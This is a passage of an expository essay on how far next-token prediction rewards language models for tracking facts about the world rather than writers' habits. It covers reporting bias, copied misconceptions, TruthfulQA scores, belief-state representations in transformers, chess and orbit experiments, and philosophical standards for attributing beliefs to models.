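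Wagner and Abend apply this reasoning to overconfidence. Suppose a model's best guess at someone's date of birth has a 40 percent chance of being right, and every other date has a lower chance. The model does best by always giving that date, so its probability of producing it should be close to 1. Many researchers have found that instruction-tuned models' token probabilities exceed their share of correct answers, and Wagner and Abend call it a category error to treat this as a failure of calibration. The finding fits their account but is not strong evidence for it, because a model that was bad at estimating its chances could show the same pattern.

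Finally, they turn from single writers to populations. In a 2022 survey, roughly 10 percent of American adults said the Earth is flat, and another 10 percent were not sure. A model that sampled its answers in those proportions would confidently tell about one user in ten that the Earth is flat. Ordinary text doesn't match the survey either, because pollsters can weight their sample to reflect the population, while a collection of web pages over-represents some groups.

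The argument shows that the two kinds of probability have no general reason to be equal, but token probabilities can still carry information about events. In the ferry example, a simple correction recovers the right answer. Wagner and Abend accept that data from one distribution can help to estimate another when the relationship between them is known, but they doubt that it is known in practice. They therefore prefer stated probabilities, although they concede that these are often poorly calibrated too. The dispute is therefore partly about how large the distortions are.

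### What writers leave out

Gordon and Van Durme use the term reporting bias for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million. "Was late" outnumbered "was on time" by 15 to 1, and "won the race" appeared more than six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners.

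The US government counts crashes, so their reporting rates can be roughly estimated. The table lists the number of crashes in the United States in 2006 and the number of times phrases such as "car crash" or "car accident" appeared in the web text.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
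| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

Planes account for 23 percent of the mentions and 0.002 percent of the crashes. The last column is a crude measure, since web pages also discuss crashes from other years and countries, and thousands of pages may discuss the same crash. Even so, its value for planes is about 18,000 times its value for cars, compared with a ratio of 18 to 1 between the two outcomes in the ferry example.

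Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to two habits. Writers leave out what readers already know or can work out, a principle the philosopher Paul Grice called the maxim of quantity, so they rarely mention that a man has two legs. They also favour what interests people, so a report on a forest fire will give the number of homes destroyed but not the number of chipmunks killed. Text still partly reflects real frequencies. "Brown hair" appears about 595,000 times and "red hair" about 383,000, though red hair is mentioned far more often than its real frequency would predict.

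Text can imply facts that the writer doesn't state. Someone who writes "Both my legs hurt" assumes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually do. Researchers at Oregon State University modelled the omissions themselves. A writer who calls someone a Canadian citizen seldom adds that the person was born in Canada, but will probably mention it if the person was born in Egypt. A program that takes this habit into account can treat an unstated birthplace as evidence that the person was born in Canada.

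Pretrained models seem to learn some facts about events more easily than others. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) gave five pretrained models 1,215 pairs of sentences. The models almost always gave "The teacher bought the laptop" a higher probability than "The laptop bought the teacher". They were less consistent in giving "The nanny tutored the boy" a higher probability than "The boy tutored the nanny".

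The reporting formula suggests one reason. An unlikely event can become common in text if writers find it interesting enough, but an impossible event has probability zero, so no reporting rate can make it common, fiction and mistakes aside. The experiment did not isolate this cause, however. Most of the impossible sentences described an object performing a human action, and a model could reject them by learning, for example, that laptops don't buy things.

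### Colours in small and large models

In Google's collection of digitised books, the phrase "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) used colours to test whether models inherit this kind of bias. They asked online workers to rate how often each of 521 familiar objects comes in each of eleven colours, and compared the ratings with how often each colour word comes before the object's name in the books. As Grice's maxim predicts, writers mentioned colour less often when it was obvious. They put a colour before the name in 5.6 percent of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and in 20.3 percent for objects that come in any colour, such as shirts.

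The researchers then had three families of small language models choose the colour in sentences such as "Most bananas are yellow". The models' rankings of the colours had a correlation of about 63 with the counts from books, but only 40 to 43 with the workers' ratings, where 100 is perfect agreement.

Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test with models of up to 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. For objects with one typical colour, picking the most frequent colour in the books is right 43.9 percent of the time. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model was right 82.3 percent of the time, and Google's largest PaLM model 80.8 percent.

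Across all the objects, PaLM's agreement with people overtook its agreement with the books as it grew, but only when the prompt contained several examples.

| Model | Examples in prompt | Correlation with people | Correlation with books |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 5 | 52.6 | 62.0 |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 5 | 66.2 | 60.1 |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 0 | 46.0 | 66.3 |

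Without examples, the largest PaLM and the largest GPT-3 still followed the books more closely than they followed people. The examples probably help by indicating a kind of text in which writers do state typical colours. The wording of the question may also help in this way. Liu and colleagues asked for the next word after "It is known that most bananas have the color", and writers are much more likely to finish that sentence with "yellow" than to choose "yellow" when they put a colour before "banana" in passing. A model can therefore give the right colour and still be an excellent predictor of text.

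Liu and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. The larger models may have learned how writers use the word "most", or memorised longer passages that mention an object's colour, and counts of neighbouring words would not detect either. The counts also come from books, not from the models' training text. The experiment shows that the larger models went beyond the crudest word counts, but not how they did so.

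### Why more captions do not teach counting

Vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, show the opposite pattern for other kinds of fact. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) observe that someone who posts a photo is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to say that 37 people are standing behind a field. They searched LAION-2B, a huge set of web image captions, and checked samples by hand. By their estimate, 1.7 percent of the captions give a count that matches the image, 0.2 percent describe what comes before or after the scene, 0.1 percent describe a spatial relation, and 0.1 percent describe something that is absent. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2 percent.

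They then tested 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a family of open models, that varied in size and amount of training data. More computation did not improve the models' grasp of spatial relations or of before and after. It improved counting, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computation. On questions with the word "not", where guessing would score 25 percent, the main OpenCLIP models scored between 11 and 14 percent because they tended to ignore the word.

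Developers train OpenCLIP to match images with captions, so these results are evidence about the captions more than about next-token log loss. LLaVA-1.5 does generate text. When it went from 7 to 13 billion parameters, its score on spatial relations rose from 37.6 to 61.7 percent, but its score on negation fell from 33.4 to 28.4 percent.

Kamath and colleagues explain that colours are easier because they are usually visible in the image, colour words are common, and they combine with nouns in a simple way. Black shoes and a black horse are much the same colour, so a model can combine "yellow" with "banana" even if the two words rarely appeared together in its training data. "Before" is harder to combine this way because a scene before a game looks nothing like a scene before an exam.

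The reporting formula adds a more general reason why both results can hold. Writers often leave out that bananas are yellow, but what they do write would be different if bananas were blue, so the text carries information about the color, and a better model can extract more of it. In contrast, "At the game today!" is about as likely a caption for a photo of 36 people as for one of 37. When $P(w \mid s)$ is the same for every count, the caption carries no information about the count, and a billion more captions like it would add none, as with the ferry site that gets half its reports wrong.

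If this is right, asking people to write different captions should work better than collecting more of the usual ones. Kamath and colleagues had people describe the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from COCO, a well-known set of captioned images, 2% of captions mentioned something absent and 2% mentioned what came before or after. When the researchers asked for such details, those shares rose to 52% and 44%.

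Training on richer data had a smaller effect. Fine-tuning the larger LLaVA-1.5 on about 26,000 examples, 39 percent of which involved counting, raised its counting score from 49.8 to 54.4 percent. The same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7 percent.

Some models whose developers keep their training data private did far better. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored 97.6 percent on spatial relations and 97.0 percent on before and after, but only 64.7 percent on negation. Qwen2-VL, with just 7 billion parameters, scored 98.3 percent on spatial relations. That result can't be due to size. It might be due to better training data, but outsiders can't check. The evidence against scale therefore applies to adding more captions of the usual kind, not to everything developers do when they build a larger model.

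### Errors that many writers share

Omission distorts frequencies even when every report is true. Shared mistakes put false reports into the text, and collecting more reports does not correct them. If writers erred independently and each was right more than half the time, the majority view would become almost certain to be right as their number grew. But writers who repeat the arthritis story are mostly copying one another, so their errors are not independent.

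The knuckle question comes from TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. Lin and colleagues wrote the questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. In 2021 the best model they tested was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, while people were truthful on 94 percent. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models did better on most language tasks. Lin and colleagues point out that this would be expected if the false answers come from the training text, since a better predictor reproduces popular misconceptions more faithfully. Because they chose questions likely to provoke such errors, the scores do not show how often the models repeated misconceptions in ordinary use.

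Scores are now much higher. Wizwand's *Trustworthiness Evaluation on TruthfulQA (Score)*, a table compiled from research papers, lists 81.9 for Qwen3-235B and 79.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2 in May 2026. The smaller Qwen3-32B scores 73.4, so the larger Qwen3 model does better, the reverse of the 2021 pattern. A second table, Wizwand's *Dialogue on TruthfulQA*, lists an unnamed proprietary model at 92.2 in March 2026.

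Most models that people test today have gone through post-training. Their scores suggest that this further training can suppress popular misconceptions, but do not show that pretraining has stopped rewarding models for predicting those misconceptions.

The scores also depend on the form of the test. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) followed the original design by having another model judge written answers, and rated an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 truthful on 70.1 percent of the questions. *TriEval* (2026) asked for a single letter on 30 of the questions and gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku a score of zero because it wrote explanations instead of letters. The models in that test most often missed questions about widely repeated cultural myths, which fits the idea of imitation, though 30 questions is a small sample. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) mentions that such tests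 also rely on the models not having seen the questions before. TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, so models may have been trained on the correct answers.

### How often people make a claim

Counting assertions is sometimes a fair guide to the truth. Gordon and Van Durme describe Knext, a program that extracts general claims from text. It found 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun, and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. But in a check of 480 of the program's claims, people judged those found at least twice to be better than those found once, and further repetitions made little difference.

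A language model might likewise treat familiar claims as true. In *On Fact and Frequency*, van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025) looked for such a link in GPT-4o-mini, LLaMA3 and DeepSeek-v2. They started with 211 false claims about the climate and, for each model, kept the ones it labelled false. They then reworded each claim in six ways that express uncertainty, such as turning it into a question or adding "it is believed that". In about a quarter of cases, the model no longer labelled the reworded claim false.

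In a separate prompt, the researchers asked each model how frequently people make a statement of that type, on a scale from 1 to 100. Statements that a model rated as more frequent were less likely to be labeled "false". Ten extra points on the scale were associated with odds of avoiding that label about 2.0 times as high for GPT-4o-mini, 1.6 times as high for DeepSeek-v2 and 1.3 times as high for LLaMA3. The link was statistically significant in all three models, but frequency explained little of the variation in two of them.

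This is weak evidence that the models mistake frequency for truth. The frequencies are the models' own estimates, not counts from their training text. Rewording a sentence can also change what it claims, as van de Sande and colleagues acknowledge. For example, "Some people believe the earth is flat" is true. Phrases such as "it is believed that" had the largest effect, and about half of the sentences with them did not get the label. If the models rated such sentences as more common, that alone could produce part of the correlation. A stronger test would include true claims that people seldom make, which a model relying on frequency should tend to reject.

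## Why predicting writers can require knowledge of the world

Reporting bias and shared mistakes make text a less accurate record of the world, but facts still influence much of what people write. When a storm cancels the morning ferry, the port enters the cancellation in its log and the news site reports it. A café on the island apologises for having no fresh bread, and a hotel guest complains online about paying for an extra night. The cancellation is a common cause of all four texts, so a model that infers it from one of them can predict the others with lower loss.

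A model could also learn direct links between the texts, such as a link from missing bread to annoyed hotel guests. Linking every pair would take six links for four texts, but 190 for twenty. A model that represents the cancellation as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that helps explain observed text, needs only twenty links, one for each text. It can also handle combinations of texts that never appeared in its training data. Both advantages matter because a model has limited parameters and most of the pages it has to predict are new.

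### One fact and many writers

Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question is equally likely to be yes or no, and each writer independently reports it correctly 80 percent of the time. Before anyone has written, the best forecast gives a 50 percent probability that the first writer will say "yes", and its expected loss is 0.693 nats.

If the first writer says "yes", the probability that the answer really is yes rises to 80 percent. The second writer can then say "yes" in two ways: the answer is yes and the writer is right, or the answer is no and the writer is wrong. The probability is

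$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68,$$

and the expected loss falls to 0.627 nats. Each further "yes" multiplies the odds that the answer is yes by four, and each "no" divides them by four, so only the lead of one answer over the other matters.

| Lead of "yes" over "no" | Probability that the answer is yes | Best forecast that the next writer says "yes" | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
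| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.693 |
| 1 | 80% | 68% | 0.627 |
| 2 | 94.1% | 76.5% | 0.546 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 79.1% | 0.513 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 79.9% | 0.501 |

When "yes" leads by five reports, the answer is almost certainly yes, but the forecast that the next writer will say yes is barely higher than it was at a lead of three. More reports cannot raise it above 80 percent, because one writer in five gets the answer wrong whatever it is, and the loss levels off near 0.500 nats per report. A model that used 99.9 percent as its forecast would be right about the fact, but its loss would average about 1.39 nats per report. Log loss therefore rewards a model for working out the fact but penalises it for overestimating how reliably writers state it.

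In this example, the model only has to count how many writers said each thing, since anyone who knows the writers' accuracy can convert the lead into a probability for the fact and back again. Connecting the count with the fact matters when some other text depends on the same fact. If the answer will soon appear in an official record, a model that has made this connection can give "yes" 99.9 percent there, while a model that has only learned how these writers behave has no basis for going above 80 percent.

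### Copied mistakes and worlds that text cannot tell apart

The example depends on the writers making their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that the first writer is right 80 percent of the time and everyone else copies that writer. After the first "yes", the best forecast gives "yes" a probability of 100 percent for every later writer, and the loss on their answers is zero. But the probability that the correct answer is yes stays at 80 percent, however many copies appear. If the first writer was wrong, a model that had the right answer would predict the copies no better than one that didn't.

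Tracking the truth lowers a model's loss only if other text depends on the truth. A model that has kept its probability at 80 percent has an expected loss of 0.500 nats when it predicts the official record. A model that treated five copied reports as independent would assign 99.9 percent and have an expected loss of 1.39 nats. Detecting that the writers copied one another therefore lowers a model's expected loss on the record. For the knuckle question, such a record might be a table of X-ray results from people who crack their knuckles, because those results depend on the state of their joints.

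Even independent reports cannot settle some questions. Four in five writers will answer "yes" if the answer is yes and writers are right 80 percent of the time, or if the answer is no and writers are wrong 80 percent of the time. Every text is equally likely in both cases, so training cannot favour a model that identifies the right answer, as with the ferry site that is wrong half the time.

People usually decide whether log loss rewards tracking the world by assuming that writers are right more often than not. Text can support that assumption when it includes what is needed to check its claims, as worked arithmetic does, but extending the assumption to medicine or history needs further support. Log loss rewards a model for extending it only if some of the text on those subjects depends on the facts in a way that the writers' opinions do not.

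### Text that records measurements

Some writers make very few mistakes because they are copying down a measurement. If $b$ is the probability that the answer is yes and $e$ is the share of reports that are wrong, the best forecast of a "yes" report is

$$f = b(1-e) + (1-b)e = b + e(1-2b).$$

The gap between the forecast and the world probability is therefore never larger than $e$. It can reach 20 percentage points for writers who are wrong one time in five, but it is at most 0.1 percentage points for a port log with one wrong entry in a thousand. Weather tables, instrument readings, election returns and football results are similarly accurate, so scoring a model's prediction of the next entry in one of these records is nearly the same as scoring its prediction of the event itself.

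The writer must also record every outcome, as a log does. Researchers report measurements carefully in the results sections of scientific papers, but they are more likely to publish striking results than dull ones, so the reporting bias remains.

The order of information on a page also affects whether knowledge of the weather helps predict the text. In a log, the model predicts Tuesday's entry from the entries up to Monday, so a better weather forecast lowers its loss. In a news story headed "Storm halts ferry", the headline makes the word "cancelled" further down easy to predict without knowledge of the weather. Such knowledge does help predict the headline itself, if the page first gives the date and the previous day's conditions.

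### Predicting a writer and being one

In an April 2023 post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can be much harder than producing it. He is responding to the claim that a model trained to predict human text can never become more capable than the people who wrote it. He suggests that the internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. A writer can make such a line by multiplying 59 and 61, but a predictor is given 3,599 first and has to factorise it. With large enough primes, this becomes practically impossible, even though the line is still easy to write.

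Yudkowsky makes the same point about mistakes. Making a mistake in a calculation takes no special skill, but a predictor has to work out which mistake the person will make. For 1241 × 123, it helps to know that the right answer is 152,643 and which steps people get wrong. A model that knew both would still give some probability to wrong answers, so, as with the 80 percent writers, its output would contain errors even though its knowledge of arithmetic was correct. Yudkowsky also mentions news stories and the results sections of papers, where perhaps no human could have predicted the next sentence.

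In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky wrote that the models' task is harder than being a human. One commenter called this comparison a type error, because human brains also predict what their senses will receive, and nobody does that perfectly either. Which task is harder depends on how well one has to do each. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only to rebut the claim that imitating human text caps a model's abilities at the human level. Another commenter saw no reason to think that networks of a realistic size could come close to perfect prediction. That doubt is compatible with Yudkowsky's point, because log loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond the writers' abilities but does not guarantee that training will find it.

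Models passed people at next-token prediction some time ago. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people read web pages one token at a time and guess the next one. They were right in 29 percent of 18,530 guesses, compared with 56 percent for GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26 and 32 percent. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, so unfamiliarity with tokens may explain part of it.

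The small models that beat people at next-token prediction wrote less coherent text than those people, so a low loss is weak evidence of understanding the world. An earlier account of the experiment, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, points out that much of the task is guessing sentence structure and word choice. A model also has to track some things that are unrelated to the subject of the text. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how researchers at Anthropic found that a Claude model, when predicting line breaks, keeps an elaborate internal record of how many characters are in the current line. The essay uses this to argue that the pressure to predict shapes a model and can give it a rich picture of the world. The example supports the first claim better than the second, since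 the length of a line is a fact about the page.

### Inferring the author

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes writing in three steps. An author has beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be, these lead to an intention to communicate something, and the intention leads to words. Because the same beliefs and desires influence everything the author writes, a model that sees only the words can predict the rest of a document better if it infers them from the beginning. If a page starts to present evidence that rutabagas are sentient, a good predictor needs some idea of what else its author would believe.

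Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. One group of authors believes a set of propositions A, a second group believes a different set B, and a third believes everything in both, contradictions included. Each article lists ten propositions that its one author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles without labeling their authors and trained a small neural network to predict them. When he sampled new articles from the network, 31 percent were consistent with an A author, 33 percent with a B author, and the other 36 percent only with an author who believed both sets. A linear classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98 percent accuracy. Setting the network's initial state to the average for A articles made it produce A propositions 89 percent of the time.

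The network had learned that each article was internally consistent, even though the encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself. Andreas stresses that a model trained on authors who disagree need not hold any belief of its own about a given proposition, because the beliefs belong to the authors it is predicting. The experiment also shows, though he does not dwell on it, that a network could predict the encyclopedia as well as possible, and identify every author who can be identified, without containing any information about which propositions are true. This is possible because nothing in the encyclopedia depends on whether A or B is correct.

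Real text gives similar results for simple properties. Andreas recounts how Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable, and predicted with 92 percent accuracy whether film reviews had high or low ratings. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews. A review's tone depends on the reviewer's opinion, which depends partly on the product, so in this case inferring the reviewer's opinion also gives the model some information about the product.

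Other models track the situation that a text describes. For laboratory instructions and text adventure games, Li and colleagues could read the properties of objects from a model's internal state with up to 97 percent accuracy, even when the text only implied those properties. When they edited that internal state to represent a full beaker as empty, the model stopped generating instructions to pour it out. These are facts within a document, which may be fiction.

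The author a model infers from its prompt also affects how often it answers questions truthfully. On TruthfulQA, a model answered about 38 percent of the questions truthfully with a default prompt. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58 percent, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to less than 20 percent. The prompts contained no information about the answers to the test questions, so the model must already have had information that its default predictions did not use. Even with the best prompt, it was wrong 42 percent of the time. This could be because careful people sometimes believe popular myths, or because the model lacked the facts.

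### Learning which sources to trust

A model can lower its loss by relying more on sources that help predict other text than on sources that don't. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether ordinary training on text teaches a model to do this. They took a database of 4,000 famous people and replaced the names with random aliases. One document could define "xyz" as Cleopatra, and another could contain a question about what xyz did, with the answer "Queen". Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers in the other documents, and definitions with the second tag never did.

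After fine-tuning a model with 2.8 billion parameters on this material, the researchers trained it on new definitions, some with each tag and all of them correct, without any questions. When they asked about the new aliases, the model did better on those whose definitions carried the reliable tag. The tags meant nothing before the experiment, so the model must have learned the difference from how well the definitions with each tag had matched the answers. The effect was small but statistically significant. It became noticeable in models with about one billion parameters, and was larger in bigger models and when the tag was a more dependable sign of a correct definition.

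When the researchers asked the model directly who an alias stood for, it did better on definitions with a tag it had not seen before than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this result, which does not fit a simple account of the model learning to trust the reliable tag. However, when they trained the model on all the material at once instead of in two stages, it did better on definitions with the reliable tag.

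In this experiment, a source counts as "reliable" if it agrees with other text. The other text was correct, so sources that agreed with it were correct too. On the web, a source can agree with most other text and still be wrong. If most people who write about cracking knuckles say it causes arthritis, a model can predict their pages better from a source that endorses the claim than from one that refutes it. A model that learned trust in this way would get closer to the truth where writers are mostly right, or where the text contains measurements. Elsewhere, it could learn to trust the sources that repeat the most popular mistakes.

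### Belief states in transformers

Next-token loss is the sum of the losses on separate predictions, and each one seems to reward only what helps predict the next token. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) states this formally. Let $\pi_t$ be the true distribution of the next token at position $t$. A summary $T_t$ of the preceding text is sufficient for prediction if $\pi_t = h(T_t)$ for some function $h$. A model with such a summary can reach the lowest possible loss at that position without any other information from the preceding text.

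Some information that doesn't help predict the next token will help predict a later one. Consider a process that produces two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. Knowing the first bit doesn't help predict the second, but without it, a model can predict the third no better than chance.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used this process to test what a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, keeps track of. A computer program generated the sequences by moving between five hidden states, and the transformer saw only the bits. An ideal observer who knew the rules but not the current state would assign a probability to each of the five states and update all five after every bit. Shai and colleagues call these probabilities a belief state.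 This process has 36 belief states, and many lead to the same forecast for the next bit.

After training, the researchers fitted a linear map from the transformer's internal activity to the ideal observer's belief states. They then measured the distance between each pair of belief states in the transformer. These distances matched those between the ideal observer's belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched the distances between next-bit forecasts with an R² of only 0.31. The transformer had therefore kept distinctions that did not affect its next prediction. It spread them over several layers, none of which contained the whole pattern.

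For a second process with three hidden states, the theory predicted that the belief states would form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The same fractal emerged gradually in the transformer's last layer during training. Shuffling which belief state went with which input made it vanish, so it was not an artefact of the fitting.

These results are good evidence that training on next tokens can produce an internal estimate of an unobserved cause. The causes were very simple, with three to five hidden states and two or three possible tokens. Shai and colleagues note that natural language would have far more belief states than a network could store separately, so a language model would have to compress them, and nobody knows which distinctions it would keep. They showed that the information is present but did not test whether the transformer updates it as an ideal observer would.

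The hidden states in these experiments are also states of the process that generated the text. Any two belief states gave different probabilities for some future bit, because otherwise the theory would have treated them as the same state. For ordinary writing, the equivalent of the hidden state includes every fact about the author and the world that could affect what comes next, but no other facts.

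### Chess models that outplay their teachers

In the example of writers who are each right 80 percent of the time, a program that sampled answers from the model's forecast would be wrong at least 20 percent of the time. A program that always chose the most likely answer would do much better, because after reports from five writers, the majority is right 94 percent of the time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in chess in *Transcendence*.

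Researchers trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the text of games from the website Lichess. The training data contained only lists of moves and final results, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300 and a third on games by players up to 1500. The researchers then rated the models by playing them against the chess program Stockfish, with 100 games at each of three levels. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how a program picks moves from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the program samples moves in proportion to their probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely one.

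At temperatures near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, sampling at a temperature of 1 could not have achieved this. A model with the lowest possible log loss reproduces the average of its players' move probabilities, so its expected result is the average of theirs, which cannot be higher than the best player's. Lowering the temperature turns the average into something like a majority vote. The improvement came mostly from a few positions, where different weak players tend to blunder in different ways.

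The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players choose more similar moves, and they found that moves in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. A vote removes mistakes that differ from player to player but keeps those that most players share. A network of this size that isn't shown the board may also be limited to a rating of around 1500, whatever games it learns from.

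Lowering the temperature did not change the models or their log loss. The predicted distribution, which accurately described weak players' moves, already contained the information about better moves. Lowering the temperature on the knuckle question would give "arthritis" every time, because that answer appears on 60 percent of the pages.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Planetary positions offer a test that avoids the problem of unreliable writers, because every number in the text is correct. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems and recorded the coordinates of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that every position became a pair of tokens, and trained a transformer with log loss to predict the next tokens. Its predictions on new solar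 systems had an R² above 0.9999.

To see whether the transformer had learned the law behind the orbits, the researchers trained it further on a small number of examples to output the gravitational force on each planet. Its predictions were poor, although a model that already represented masses and distances should have learned the task quickly. The researchers also searched for the formula that best described its answers in each of five samples of solar systems, and found five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's law. A model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

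Missing information may explain part of this failure. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but a small planet follows almost the same orbit as a heavier one would, so the coordinates contain little information about its mass. But missing information can't explain the whole failure, because three of the five formulas leave out the distance from the sun, which the coordinates do provide.

Vafa and colleagues ran similar tests on the board game Othello. They trained several kinds of network on lists of moves, and the networks' top predictions were legal at least about 90 percent of the time. When further trained to output the whole board, a network often got some squares wrong, but its incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. On new tasks, the networks also tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves.

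This seems to conflict with the belief-state experiments, where the transformer kept distinctions that its next prediction did not need. Two Othello boards with the same legal moves now can have different ones later, so the boards can be distinguished from the full text of the game. One possible reason for the difference is that a transformer has access to the whole list of moves at each step, so it can work out only the part of the board it needs for the current prediction. The tests also measure different things. Shai and colleagues looked for information inside a network, whereas Vafa and colleagues looked at how a network generalises when it learns something new, and a network could contain the full board without relying on it.

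In a follow-up study, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to the tokens. Tokens for neighbouring bins begin training as unrelated symbols, and the transformer never fully learned which bins were close together. The researchers gave a new transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, trained it with squared error instead of log loss, and added noise to the past positions so that it would learn to recover from its own errors. Its predictions improved, but what it learned depended on how many past positions it was given.

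| Past positions visible | Match with gravitational force (R²) | Match with the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The transformer represented the force, as Newton's law requires, when it was given two of the planet's positions. When it was given a hundred, it represented the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit, a kind of orbit that the astronomer Johannes Kepler had described before Newton explained it. The version that represented the ellipse predicted better, because fitting a curve to a hundred points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two. Rewarding accuracy would therefore favour representing the ellipse over representing the force in this case.

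The ellipse also describes the orbit correctly, so the transformer had learned something about the world. For one planet around a fixed sun, Kepler's ellipse and Newton's law give the same positions, so even perfect data could not reward a model for preferring the law. Records of three bodies of similar mass could reward that preference, because the law still applies to them but their paths are not ellipses.

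## Whether a model holds beliefs apart from its predicted words

A model that predicts fallible writers may compute the probability that a claim is true, but pretraining only requires it to output a forecast of what the next writer will say. Anyone who wants that probability has to look beyond the model's predictions, and has to decide what would make it the model's belief and not just a step in a calculation.

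### Token probabilities as degrees of belief

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition. Researchers often attribute credences to language models, and Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that most of these researchers mean it literally. Many want models to report their own confidence honestly, and some warn that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if the model might have confidence of its own.

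Getting a model's credence in a proposition from the probabilities it assigns to pieces of text requires a rule. Keeling and Street use the example of the proposition that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. One rule adds up the probabilities of "Yes" and its synonyms, then normalizes the total against the probabilities of the words for "No", as the True-or-False method does.

Keeling and Street reject this rule because it discards answers such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim. If a model gives 70 percent to "Yes" and 12 percent to "probably", there is no obvious way to combine the two into one number. The probabilities also change when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning, and there is no reason to think one wording reveals the credence better than the others.

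When a model states a probability, such as "75 percent", it gives one of several answers it could have given. Asking it a hundred times gives a distribution of answers, but the shape of that distribution depends on the temperature and other settings that the user chooses. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, with no words excluded. Even then, they know of no mechanism that would make the frequencies of the answers match a credence. In a base model, log loss instead rewards matching the text distribution.

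They conclude that models may have credences but that the evidence is inconclusive. A model that navigates a simulated room might rely on degrees of confidence about the room or on statistical patterns in language. They argue mainly against reading a credence directly off the output, which leaves open what researchers might find inside the network.

### Four conditions for belief

Some critics hold that a system that only predicts the next token cannot have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how the system does it. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, not for being right, yet people track the truth in many areas because tracking it helped our ancestors leave descendants.

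Economists can measure a person's beliefs by offering bets, or by paying for forecasts under a strictly proper scoring rule. A language model can't receive the money, but researchers can inspect and alter everything inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a way the network marks a sentence as true or false and uses that mark when generating text. They set four conditions, which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

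The first, accuracy, requires that the marks be mostly right on subjects where the model should have the answer, since false beliefs would not help explain why the model performs well. The second, coherence, requires that a sentence and its negation get opposite marks, and that two wordings of the same claim get the same one. Uniformity requires one method of reading the marks to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Without it, researchers could not apply a method developed on settled questions to open ones.

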